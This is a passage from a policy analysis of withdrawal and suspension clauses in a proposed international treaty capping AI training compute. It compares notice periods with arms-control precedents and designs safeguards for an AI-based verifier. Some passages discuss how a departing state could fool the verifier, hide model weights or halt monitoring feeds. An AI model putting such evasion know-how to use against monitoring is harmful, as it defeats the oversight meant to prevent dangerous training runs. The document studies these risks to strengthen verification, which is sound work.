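*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) contains the most demanding exit clause so far. Article XV keeps the supreme-interests wording and requires twelve months' notice. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the cap in the treaty between A and B.

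During those months, the withdrawing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must send its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment abroad, into custody that the treaty's Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. A group of chips counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. After the withdrawal, the remaining parties may still take what the draft calls Protective Actions against a state working towards superintelligence. These range from cyber sabotage to, as a last resort, military strikes.

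| | ABM Treaty, Article XV | NPT, Article X | Draft AI treaty, Article XV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the events | The leaver | The leaver; the Security Council may respond | The leaver |
| Statement of reasons | Required | Required | Not required |
| Who receives notice | The other party | All parties and the Security Council | The treaty's technical body |
| Notice period | Six months | Three months | Twelve months |
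| Duties written into the clause | None beyond notice | None beyond notice | Give up or disable AI chips; remain open to Protective Actions |

Scher and colleagues say they found little precedent for these terms. They fear that if one country leaves and races towards superintelligence, others will follow. They also mention harsher options they left out: switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, chips that need continuing licences from several parties, and data centres in third countries, whose governments could seize the equipment if its owner left.

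A reader who commented on the draft online called the withdrawal terms undercooked. The reader asked what superpower would hand power to a body if it could never take that power back, and recalled that the Soviet Union had rejected international control of nuclear weapons after the Second World War. In reply, one of the draft's authors claimed no special expertise in this area and little confidence in the particular terms, but expected states to sign only if their leaders were already very worried about superintelligence. Members would then keep AI chips away from outsiders, so a state outside the agreement would either have no chips or risk having the members disrupt its work.

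That reply is persuasive for a state that imports its chips, but much weaker for the United States and China. They are the first two members of the Executive Council, which approves inspections and amendments by consensus, so if either gave notice of withdrawal, it would sit on the council supervising its own disarmament. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, had a council of fifteen that decided most matters by majority. A withdrawing state could not have blocked that council alone, but a superpower would have had even less reason to join.

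The clause also places the same burden on a victim of cheating as on a cheat. Suppose B secretly breaks the cap and A decides to leave as a result. Under Article XV, A would have to spend its last year giving up its chips while B kept its own. A would do better to stay and cheat too, or to leave without notice. If the treaty between A and B has a rule of this kind, the rule should not apply when the verifier has found the other party in breach and the neutral keyholders have confirmed the finding.

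### Duties that outlast the exit

Several governments proposed milder terms for the NPT after North Korea's exit. The European Union wanted inspections to continue after a state left, covering the nuclear equipment it had developed for peaceful purposes, and wanted imported equipment frozen and then dismantled or returned. Japan urged suppliers to secure a right to take back what they had sold. A panel of former leaders appointed by the UN Secretary-General suggested that any notice of withdrawal should immediately trigger a check on whether the state had complied so far. The 2005 conference adopted none of these proposals, and withdrawal was still on the agenda in 2026.

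Even if members had adopted these terms earlier, they would have recovered little from North Korea. Bunn and Rhinelander explain that it made its plutonium in a reactor copied from a published British design, and that the uranium was probably its own. The problem is worse with AI because A can copy the weights of a forbidden model onto a few drives and hide them, while a reactor stays where it is. Chips are easier to count, so the duties that survive withdrawal should mostly concern them.

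One such duty would be for A's devices to keep recording for a fixed time after the cap stops binding A. Unlike a longer notice period, this would let A train whatever it liked while B watched. B would know how fast A was progressing and would not have to assume the worst. A might accept this if B's devices stayed on as well, since B would also be free to train once a treaty between the two had ended. The check that the UN panel wanted is easy to add, since the verifier could start re-running a much larger sample of A's declared work on the day A gives notice.

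**What a departing state may take.** Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China everything that the technical body receives or produces, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Article XV makes no provision for that information when one of them leaves, so the departing state would keep a detailed account of where its rival's chips were and how they had been used. The verifier in C releases only verdicts, so A would leave with a list of months in which B was compliant. This is a strong reason to release only verdicts, because no clause can undo what A's officials have already learned.

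A would also know the model. A's engineers approved every version and may have found weaknesses they never reported. If a remaining party, D, is friendly to A, A could teach it how to fool the verifier. The commission should collect any copies that A holds, and engineers from the remaining parties should retrain and retest the model soon after A leaves.

**Data and logs.** A will want the verifier to delete its records because they reveal how A trains its models, while B will want to keep them as evidence. The commission could encrypt the full records with a key split among the keyholders, open them only to settle a question about the period before the withdrawal, and destroy them after an agreed number of years. It could keep the cryptographic commitments much longer and use them to check any data A later produced in its defense. But A could refuse to produce any data, so the commitments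 cannot replace the full records in the early years.

A state that withdraws remains responsible for its earlier breaches, and Joyner, who takes the withdrawing state's side on most points, accepts this. An AI verifier will not have finished judging A's conduct when A leaves, because its last monthly report on A will come out afterwards and some earlier months may still be "undetermined". The treaty should therefore authorise the verifier to finish judging every month up to the hour of exit. The commission should preserve the version of the model that was running at the time, along with its surrounding software. A newer model might reach different conclusions from the same records, and A would say that its former partners had retrained the model to find it guilty.

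**Keeping the verifier running for the others.** If A leaves a treaty that also includes B and D, the remaining parties still need verdicts on each other. Much of the system may have come from A, which no longer owes them software updates or spare parts after it withdraws. Any promise it made not to apply export controls has ended too. The licence to use the model's weights should therefore be permanent and expressly survive the withdrawal of the state that supplied them. The commission should also buy spare parts during the notice period, while A still has a duty to cooperate.

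A's key needs a new holder. Without one, if the verifier develops a fault that favours B, a shutdown will need all three neutral votes, and nearly half of necessary shutdowns fail at that threshold. Giving the key to D restores the fifth vote. The transfer should happen only when A leaves, because A is still under verification during the notice period and may have good reason to vote to stop a faulty verifier. A should lose its vote earlier only on matters that will outlast its membership, such as next year's budget or a new version of the model.

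## Setting the length of notice

Notice gives the remaining parties time to prepare for a departure. When A announces that it will leave, B may need to find other ways of watching A's data centres, strengthen its defences against whatever A might build, and restart its own AI research. B has that time only if A's devices keep sending data until the withdrawal takes effect. If A unplugs them when it gives notice, it can begin a forbidden training run the same day, so even a six-month notice period would give B no time to prepare.

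The NPT's notice period failed in this way in 2003, because North Korea had already expelled the inspectors when it announced its withdrawal.

### The minimum

The response time, *R*, is how long B needs to protect itself, counted from the day of notice. The breakout time, *T*, is how long A needs after monitoring ends to gain the advantage that the treaty forbids. If notice lasts *N* months, A can't have its advantage before month *N* + *T*, and B is ready in month *R*. B is therefore safe if *N* + *T* is at least *R*, so notice must last at least *R* − *T* months.

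Suppose B needs nine months to prepare after A gives notice, and A needs three months after leaving to gain an advantage. The minimum notice is six months, because A would then gain its advantage at the end of month nine, just as B finishes preparing. With only four months' notice, A would be ahead for two months before B was ready. If AI progress cuts A's three months (*T*) to one, the minimum rises to eight.

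The breakout time *T* is three months if training the model takes all the computing A's 100,000 chips can do in that time, which is about 31 times the cap. If researchers found a way to train the same model with a third of the computing, *T* would fall to one month even if A bought no more chips.

A can also shorten *T* while it is still bound, because buying chips, building data centres and writing training code need not break the cap. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between two rival countries and assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If A's chips multiplied at that rate after it gave notice, a run that would have taken three months on the day of notice would take half as long by the end of month six, and the minimum notice would rise from six months to about 7.8. A ban on adding chips during the notice period would bring it back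 to six. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows yearly limits on chip production even before notice is given, so that no member can stockpile chips for a quick breakout after leaving.

### How quickly breakout time shrinks

Gan finds that breakout gets faster during a pause even if both countries comply, because both stop advancing their models but keep adding chips. In the main example, a country six months behind needs 12 months at the start of the pause to catch up with a leader that has stopped. After two years of pause, it needs 5.74 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs 4.4 months at the start of the pause.

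The six-month gap is realistic. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The catch-up times are less certain because they depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative.

B has more to fear from a departing state that is already level with it than from one that must catch up before gaining an advantage. Gan's scenario runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with the second half of the progress made in the last three. Suppose A and B freeze their models at the halfway point. By Gan's equations, A could cover the rest in about three months if it left at once, about a month and a half if it left after a one-year pause, and less than four weeks after a two-year pause.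 If B still needs nine months to respond, the minimum notice is six months with no pause, seven and a half after one year, and just over eight after two.

A one-month breakout is therefore plausible within two years of signing, at least in a scenario this fast, and a six-month notice period would be too short well before then. Scher and colleagues provide for a review conference every three years but accept that the interval may need to be shorter. The drafters would do better to write a schedule into the treaty that lengthens the notice period automatically unless A and B agree otherwise. The period should increase in small monthly steps, because a large annual increase would give a state that was considering withdrawal a reason to announce it the week before. Each increase should apply only to notices given later, because otherwise A's exit date could be postponed after it had given notice.

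### The maximum

If A thinks it is in danger, it will not agree to stay under the cap for eight months. It might refuse to sign a treaty that required this, or sign and then leave without notice when the danger came.

Finke recommends four months' notice, based on an estimate of how long a threatened member could wait to be free of the limit. In his scenario, a state outside the agreement that was far behind has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest actual build of a frontier data centre took around four, and Finke uses the shorter time.

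His argument therefore sets a maximum length of notice, and *R* − *T* sets a minimum. Even four months may be too long if the members discover the building site late. If they spot it by satellite when construction is half finished, a member that gives notice that day stays bound for two months after the outsider's data centre opens. Finke accepts that his figure depends on the members having no reliable way to predict or prevent an outsider's growth, and on construction not getting faster.

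The scenario is less of a problem for a treaty with only two parties. An outsider that threatens A probably threatens B as well, and the two can agree to lift the cap at any time, since the Vienna Convention lets parties end a treaty by consent. A needs a right to leave on its own mainly when B doesn't see the same threat, or when B is the threat. If the neutral keyholders have confirmed that B broke the cap, B has little claim to a long warning, and the treaty could let A leave the cap within weeks. If the treaty has a third member, D, that did nothing wrong, D would still need time to prepare, so A's devices should keep recording for the full notice period even though the cap no longer binds A.

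### What states have accepted

Existing treaties show how much notice governments have been willing to give:

| Treaty | Notice required | Further limits on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | None |
| New START, on nuclear arms (2010) | Three months | None |
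| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | None |
| START, on nuclear arms (1991) | Six months | None |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | One year | No notice in the first year |
| Kyoto Protocol, on greenhouse gases (1997) | One year | No notice in the first three years |
| Paris Agreement, on climate (2015) | One year | No notice in the first three years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Twelve months | Longer for a state in an armed conflict |
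| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | No exit for about the first 14 years |

Finke's appendix gives six months for the NPT, but Article X of that treaty requires three.

Most withdrawal clauses require more notice than Finke's four months. Finke places his figure at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in the 86 international agreements, 24 of them environmental, that Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied in *Exit, No Exit*. Koremenos and Nau also found that notice periods tend to be longer in agreements that members are more tempted to break. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, reports that 70% of a broader sample of agreements contain withdrawal provisions, and argues that details such as the notice period stop states from using these provisions opportunistically.

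An AI treaty would create a strong temptation to cheat, which is a reason for long notice. Yet several weapons treaties require only three months, though the temptation there is also strong. One likely reason is that a state that fears attack insists on a quick exit. Another is that breakout used to be slow. A national missile defence takes years to build, so when the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia had much longer to respond than the six months' notice the treaty required. A state that leaves an AI treaty could need only weeks to break out.

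Twelve months is the most common notice period in environmental agreements. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) covers 619 agreements signed between 1994 and 2014. About 34% required exactly 12 months' notice, just over a quarter required less and about 2% required more. The other 36% or so gave no notice period. Twelve months is also the Vienna Convention's default when a treaty has no withdrawal clause but its nature implies a right to leave.

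Peacock and colleagues found that states were more likely to sign agreements with longer notice periods, which suggests that a long period need not put governments off, since it also binds their partners. But a state that quits a fisheries agreement rarely endangers its neighbours' survival, so the finding may not apply to rivals in AI. The same study found that states favour notice periods they have accepted before, and suggested that treaty experts like familiar wording even when better options exist. Arms control lawyers could easily copy the NPT's three-month period out of habit, but that would be too short for B in every example above.

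### When the minimum exceeds the maximum

If B needs six months' warning and A will accept at most four, no notice period satisfies both. A five-month compromise would leave B exposed for a month and still bind A for longer than it can tolerate. The drafters have to reduce the warning B needs or extend the time A will accept.

Shortening B's response time is the most promising way. Suppose B's nine months consist of five to set up its own means of watching A and four to prepare its defences. If B already has satellites, analysts and informants in place as standby monitoring, it can skip the first five months:

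| B's response time | A's breakout time | Minimum notice | Within a four-month maximum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months | Three months | Six months | No |
| Nine months | One month | Eight months | No |
| Four months | Three months | One month | Yes |
| Four months | One month | Three months | Yes |

B could also respond faster by keeping a large training programme ready to start. But that would shorten B's own breakout time, and A would then need more notice from B. Standby monitoring doesn't have this drawback because watching a rival's data centres does not help B train a model. If the monitoring also covers outsiders, it can raise the maximum notice period. A member that sees an outsider's chip purchases a year ahead can safely give more than four months' notice.

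Satellites can show that a data centre is running hot, but not what its chips are computing, so B may need some time after the verifier shuts down to work out what A is doing. Cost also limits B's standby monitoring. In Gan's model, a pause is worth keeping only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than it gains. This holds for 18.9 months in the main example and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but if it costs twice as much, the pause is never worthwhile. A second system as expensive as the verifier could therefore make the pause not worth keeping, so B should build standby monitoring mostly from intelligence services it would pay for anyway.

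Parts of the verification system will take time to set up, and the drafters could forbid notice of withdrawal until they are working, as the Paris Agreement did for its first three years. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave that agreement, but the exit took effect only in November 2020, and the country rejoined under the next president about three months later. It would be hard to persuade states to accept a three-year wait in an AI treaty, but they might accept six or twelve months.

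The alternative is to lengthen A's breakout time, which Scher and colleagues propose to do by taking the departing state's chips. This protects B better than any warning, but a threatened state is the least likely to agree to give them up before it leaves.

### Notice for an emergency pause

An emergency pause needs a notice period of minutes or hours, because a verifier that an intruder has taken over cannot be left running for months. The length depends on whether the pause stops the model or the data feeds.

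Pausing only the model requires almost no notice, because the devices in A and B keep recording. When the technical staff stop the model over a failed integrity check, an automatic message should reach both parties and all the keyholders in the same minute. When A or B orders the pause, an hour's notice would let the servers save their work and the keyholders' duty officers join a call. If A orders it, B could also use the hour to put its own analysts on alert.

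Halting a data feed is more dangerous because breakout time starts running immediately, so the chips behind that feed should be switched off first. Scher and colleagues have a similar rule. If inspectors can't verify what chips are doing, the owner must power them down, and inspectors or approved devices must confirm that they stay off. At a large site this might take several hours, so that would be the natural notice period. If the device is leaking secrets, switching off the chips also stops new secrets from reaching it.

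Sometimes a feed will fail before anyone can switch off the chips. The treaty could allow for this with a yearly budget of unmonitored computing, set for example at a tenth of the cap, or 10²⁴ operations. A's full 100,000 chips would use up the budget in about seven hours, while a site with 10,000 chips would take nearly three days. Counting operations works better than counting gaps in monitoring, because A can spread one training run over several gaps.

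*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, the earlier version of the MIRI draft, allows the head of the treaty's agency to change certain technical limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council seeks consensus for 24 hours and then votes. A pause of the verifier could also take effect immediately and end automatically unless the keyholders extend it, but thirty days would be far too long for a halt in the feeds.

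The draft's complaints procedure is also too slow for this purpose. A state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. That is faster than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days for a clarification, but A could finish a run at the cap in just under three days. A state that halts a feed should have to explain why within hours and let engineers inspect the fault the same day.

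State A might still try to use a pause to leave without notice, by halting its feeds, citing a fault and never reconnecting them. The treaty should therefore set a deadline for restoring the feeds. If A misses it without the keyholders' consent, A is in breach from that hour, even if it claims that repairs are still under way.

A could also give proper notice and then keep its feeds off for much of the notice period. To prevent this, each hour that A's feeds are down should delay its exit by an hour, unless A's chips are verifiably off. Only interruptions on A's side should count. If pauses ordered by B also delayed the exit, B could keep A in the treaty by repeatedly pausing the verifier.

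## Providing for suspension short of withdrawal

A state that halts its data feeds and keeps finding reasons not to reconnect them gains much of what it would gain by withdrawing, without announcing that it has left. Governments often prefer this because withdrawal takes months, requires formal notice and is hard to reverse. A government can suspend its cooperation in a day and resume it almost as quickly if the other side offers something in return. In the meantime, the other parties cannot be sure whether it is bargaining, protecting itself or hiding something, so they are slower to retaliate than they would be after an open withdrawal.

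### What the law allows

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) lets parties suspend a treaty if its terms allow this, or at any time if all of them consent (Article 57). Article 60 also allows suspension after a material breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured state may suspend all or part of it. In a larger treaty, a state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party may also suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes the position of every party. A cap on AI training would probably meet that test, because a forbidden model in one state would endanger all the others equally.

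Under Article 65, a state that relies on a breach must notify the others in writing and wait at least three months unless the case is especially urgent. A's chips can reach the cap in just under three days, so almost any party to an AI treaty could claim urgency. The drafters should write their own timetable, as Article 60 allows.

During a suspension, Article 72 releases the states concerned from the suspended duties towards each other but leaves the rest of their legal relationship in place. They must also refrain from acts that tend to obstruct resumption. A would break that duty if it lawfully halted its feeds and then scrapped the monitoring devices or moved its chips to unlisted buildings.

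The law of countermeasures also lets an injured state withhold something it owes to a state that has wronged it, even if the treaty contains no right to suspend. Article 49 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allows this only temporarily and only to induce the wrongdoer to comply. As far as possible, the injured state must act in a way that lets it resume performance later. In a draft commentary, the International Law Commission said that countermeasures are essentially temporary and are no longer justified once they have achieved their purpose. The commission added that a countermeasure is more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same obligation as the breach or a closely related one.

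Those two pieces of advice conflict in a treaty on AI. If B breaks the cap, the most closely related response is for A to break it too, but A cannot reverse a training run. Even if A deleted the weights afterwards, B could not know that A had kept no copy. Halting A's feeds is also irreversible, because nobody can recreate the missing records. A could respond reversibly by leaving its devices recording but withholding the records until B complies.

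### New START

New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. The two also exchanged declarations of their forces twice a year, and notified each other when missiles and launchers moved or changed status. These exchanges ended in stages:

- **March 2020.** Both governments paused inspections because of the pandemic.
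- **8 August 2022.** With the United States pressing to restart, Russia barred inspections of its bases. It argued that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States.
- **28 November 2022.** Russia postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission, which was due to open in Cairo the next day.
- **21 February 2023.** President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. Russia stopped its declarations and its notifications under the treaty.
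- **March to June 2023.** The United States withheld its own declaration. On 1 June it stopped most notifications, ended the sharing of missile-test data and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.
- **5 February 2026.** The treaty expired.

Russia said it would stay within the limits on warheads and launchers until the treaty expired, and the United States said it would do the same as long as Russia did. They also continued to notify each other of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

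New START has a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause, and the United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid. It described the steps it took in response as lawful countermeasures that it could reverse if Russia returned to compliance. Russia never did, so no one found out how easily the United States could have reversed them.

The pause of 2020 did more damage than it seemed to at the time because it had no end date, although neither side meant it as a political act. By August 2022 no inspector had visited Russia for more than two years, so Russia could keep inspectors out by refusing a restart, without having to expel anyone. An open-ended pause turns a system that runs by default into one that needs everyone's consent to run again, even when all the parties had good reasons for pausing.

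The limits seem to have lasted much longer than the inspections. In its reports to Congress, the US government could not certify Russia's compliance, but judged that Russia had stayed near the warhead limit, perhaps exceeding it slightly at times. The United States could still watch missile silos and submarine bases by satellite, and a large build-up would have taken long enough for it to notice. If the treaty had ended automatically when Russia suspended it, the limits would have lost their legal force three years earlier. An unlawful suspension of a shared verifier should therefore put the suspending state in breach but leave the cap in force. The cap would still be more fragile than the warhead limit, because satellite images cannot show what a chip is computing.

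### The INF Treaty

The United States combined suspension with withdrawal when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and required six months' notice of withdrawal.

The United States had accused Russia for years of testing and deploying a cruise missile, the 9M729, that the INF Treaty banned. On 4 December 2018 it declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violations. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave notice of withdrawal and suspended its obligations under the treaty. Putin announced that Russia would suspend its obligations too. In March the Pentagon said it had begun making components for missiles of the banned type, and that this work was reversible if Russia complied before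 August. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the suspension did not stop any monitoring. But it removed most of the practical value of the notice period. Although Russia still got six months' warning that the treaty would end, the ban on building missiles stopped applying to the United States on the first day.

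This would be much more dangerous with AI. In the earlier example, A needs three months to break out and B needs nine months to protect itself, so six months' notice is just enough. If A suspended the cap on the day it gave notice, it would gain its advantage after three months and leave B exposed for the next six. The treaty should therefore bar a party that has given notice from suspending the cap on its own authority.

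The American position had some merit, because it is unreasonable to bind a state for six months to a ban that its rival is already breaking. But the United States had decided on its own that Russia was in breach, and Russia disputed this. Requiring the neutral keyholders to confirm a breach before the victim can leave the cap early would delay a real victim by a few weeks at most, and it would prevent a state from leaving early on a pretext.

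### Iran since July 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a twelve-day air campaign against Iran, and the United States joined it, bombing nuclear sites that the IAEA had been inspecting. Within days of the ceasefire, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. The law took effect on 2 July and barred inspections until Iran's Supreme National Security Council was satisfied that the country's nuclear sites and scientists were safe. The last inspectors left on 4 July.

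By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the June attacks had not touched, according to a statement by Rafael Grossi, the agency's head (IAEA, 2025). The bombed sites stayed closed. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Najafi (2025), speaking for Iran, blamed the situation on the American and Israeli attacks. Iran International's *IAEA wants full reengagement with Iran, chief says* (2025) reported that the IAEA's board had called on Iran to account for its enriched uranium "without delay". Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume, which it had already called void after snapback restored UN sanctions in September.

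The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). Iran's government replied that inspectors could visit the enrichment sites only after a final deal (Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026)). The visits did not take place. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first referral of this kind in twenty years (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In October Grossi asked the Council for immediate access, which he said Iran was legally obliged to grant (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to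 grant access* (2026)).

Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in November that it could not discuss monitoring while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) also reports that Iran promised to resume full inspections as soon as "legal and actual conditions" allowed. Iran complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to keep what it learned confidential. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the IAEA board meeting on 19 November that no technical obstacle prevented inspections. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

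Iranian legislators have prepared for withdrawal from the NPT. In September one submitted an urgent proposal to leave, arguing that membership had brought Iran only harm. Another, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, replied that senior officials had ruled out leaving. In Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), he argues that Iran should leave only once it has a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal could harm the country. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described the continuing debate as intense, although the result of the American midterm elections seemed to have made a new full-scale attack less likely for the moment. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, the head of parliament's national security committee, said that withdrawal bills were registered and that parliament would pass them urgently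 if the leadership decided to leave (Haqqin.az's *Иран готов экстренно выйти из ДНЯО* (2026)). Iran had not given notice of withdrawal by early December.

Ardestani's remark helps explain why a state would rather suspend than leave. Suspension has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites for seventeen months without starting the NPT's three-month notice period, and the registered bills give Iran another threat to use in negotiations. But suspension also led to the referral to the Security Council, and it did not protect Iran from a second attack.

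Iran also had a better reason for suspending than Russia did. Two states, one of them a permanent member of the Security Council, had bombed sites under inspection, and the Hürriyet Daily News reports that the IAEA called the situation unprecedented. The law's weakness is its condition for resuming cooperation. No outside body can establish that Iran's facilities are safe, and no foreign government can guarantee it permanently, so the suspension lasts until Iran's own security council decides otherwise. A party to an AI treaty might have a similar fear, because an attacker could use a list of declared data centres to choose targets. The treaty should allow for that fear, but with a test that someone other than the suspending party can apply.

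### Why a gap cannot be filled afterwards

Inspectors rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what they have monitored. They measure the uranium in a container once, then seal the container and point a camera at it. If the seal is intact and the recording complete on their next visit, they can vouch for the contents without measuring them again. If the record is broken, they have to measure the contents again, and the new measurement shows only what is in the container now.

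The IAEA last calculated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms, enough for as many as ten bombs by Grossi's estimate. Its guidelines call for a check every month, and it has now missed about seventeen. If inspectors return and find all 440.9 kilograms, the gap in monitoring that stock will matter much less. If they find only 400, the missing material would be nearly enough for a bomb, and weighing the rest would not show whether it is under rubble or in a hidden workshop. The agency knows even less about a new enrichment plant near Isfahan. Inspectors had to cancel their first visit, due on the day the June 2025 strikes began, so the agency has no earlier inspection record to work from. The Associated Press reports that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

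Inspectors' confidence keeps falling for as long as they lack access to monitoring data. Iran withheld camera recordings from the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, quotes the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, telling its board that his confidence in continuity of knowledge had been declining and had recently dropped much further.

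A gap in AI monitoring would be harder to repair. New START limited warheads, which inspectors could have counted again after any interruption. The treaty between A and B limits an activity, and once a forbidden training run is over there may be nothing left to count except a file that fits on a few drives. The cost of a pause depends on whether the devices kept recording:

| Length of the pause | Only the model stops | A's feeds and recording stop, with all its chips on |
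|---|---|---|
| One day | Verdicts come a day late | A could do about a third of the capped amount of training |
| One week | A week of records to catch up on | About 2.4 times the cap |
| 30 days | Another 30 days to catch up, at double speed | About 10 times the cap |
| 17 months, as in Iran | Another 17 months to catch up, at double speed; the model is badly out of date | About 180 times the cap |

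If only the model stops, the parties lose time but can recover the evidence. The delay still matters because a breach on the first day of a 30-day pause stays hidden for at least 30 days, which delays B's response by as much. Faster servers shorten the catch-up period after the pause. A verifier that processes records four times as fast as they arrive would clear a 30-day backlog in ten days while also handling new records.

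If recording stops, the harm rises sharply once A has had time to finish a training run at the cap, and a month's gap could yield a far more capable model. A long gap also gives A time to move hardware. Suppose 4,000 of its 100,000 chips are missing when the monitors return. Those chips can do 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the cap in about 72 days. Even with the verifier running normally again, A could use them to train five forbidden models a year.

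### Writing the suspension clause

The treaty should list the permitted grounds for a suspension and say what may stop in each case. The time limits below are illustrations:

| Ground | What may stop | What must continue | Longest halt without the keyholders' approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model may be faulty or corrupted | The model | All recording and data feeds | 48 hours |
| A device may be leaking secrets | The feed from that site | Monitoring that confirms the site's chips are off | Two weeks |
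| Inspectors are in physical danger | Visits to the affected sites | All recording and data feeds | 30 days |
| The neutral keyholders have confirmed that the other party broke the cap | Delivery of the injured party's records | Recording, and the verifier's work on the violator | 30 days |

Disputes over tariffs, sanctions or a war elsewhere should not be grounds for suspension, so the list omits them. Russia linked its suspension of New START to Western support for Ukraine, and a clause that allowed such reasons would let any crisis end the monitoring. Inspectors' travel problems should not count either, at least while the devices work. If A's engineers cannot get visas for B, the commission can send engineers from C or another neutral state.

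A halt for a leaking device can safely last two weeks because the chips at that site are off. While they are off, A cannot train anything there and loses money every day, so it has its own reasons to finish the repair.

Physical danger is the hardest ground for suspension to define. An epidemic or an air raid may make visits impossible, but neither is a reason to unplug a working device. If an attack destroys the device but not the chips, A should switch the chips off or move them, under supervision, to a site with a working device. A might refuse during a war, especially if B carried out the attack, and no clause is likely to preserve verification between states that are bombing each other. A clause could still provide for the monitors to return afterwards. The neutral keyholders, not A's security council, should decide whether the danger has passed, and they should have to renew their decision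 every 30 days.

A suspension should end automatically when its time limit runs out. To extend it, A must persuade three of the five keyholders, at least two of them neutral. B should not have to find votes to restart the system, the way the United States in effect needed Russia's agreement to restart New START's inspections. If A stays disconnected without approval, it is in breach from a known time and must turn off the unmonitored chips.

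A government in Iran's position might ignore such a deadline, but it could no longer claim to be acting lawfully, and B would not have to spend months arguing about whether the suspension was reasonable. But ambiguity sometimes preserves an agreement, as when North Korea suspended its withdrawal notice in 1993 and later froze its plutonium production. That is a reason to let the keyholders extend a halt while talks are making progress, but a weaker reason to leave out the deadline, because A could finish several training runs during the talks.

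The devices should keep recording during every suspension except one caused by the device itself. Their signatures stop A from altering records that it is entitled to withhold, but not from leaving out an hour. Each hour, the device could therefore compute a commitment, a 32-byte code, from that hour's records and the previous hour's code, and send only the code to C. Anyone who later receives the records can repeat the calculation. If A has changed or removed a single hour, that hour's code and every later one will fail to match. The codes total only 768 bytes a day. A could still refuse to hand over the records, but it could not replace them with a false set without being detected.

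**Holding the sealed data.** A will want to keep the withheld records, but could then easily lose or destroy them. B will want them held in C, but A might fear that someone there will read them. The devices could encrypt the records and write two copies, one for A and one for C. If A does not want a copy to leave the country during a crisis, couriers could take the drives each week to C's embassy in A's capital, which A's police may not lawfully enter. Opening the records should require three keyholders, two of them neutral, so that neither A nor B could open them alone or stop the others from doing so. Once the records are open, only the verifier should read them, and it should release only the overdue verdicts.

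Losing its current view of A still puts pressure on B, though A might object that the countermeasure is weak because B knows the records will eventually be disclosed. A suspension that gave A permanent secrecy would go beyond what the law of countermeasures is meant to permit.

### Before the verdicts count again

Restarting the servers takes minutes, but a verdict from a restarted verifier can trigger penalties, and the accused state will look for any flaw in the restart. The treaty should therefore let the model run for a period before its verdicts regain legal force. During that period, A and B would receive provisional verdicts that they could use as warnings but not as grounds for penalties.

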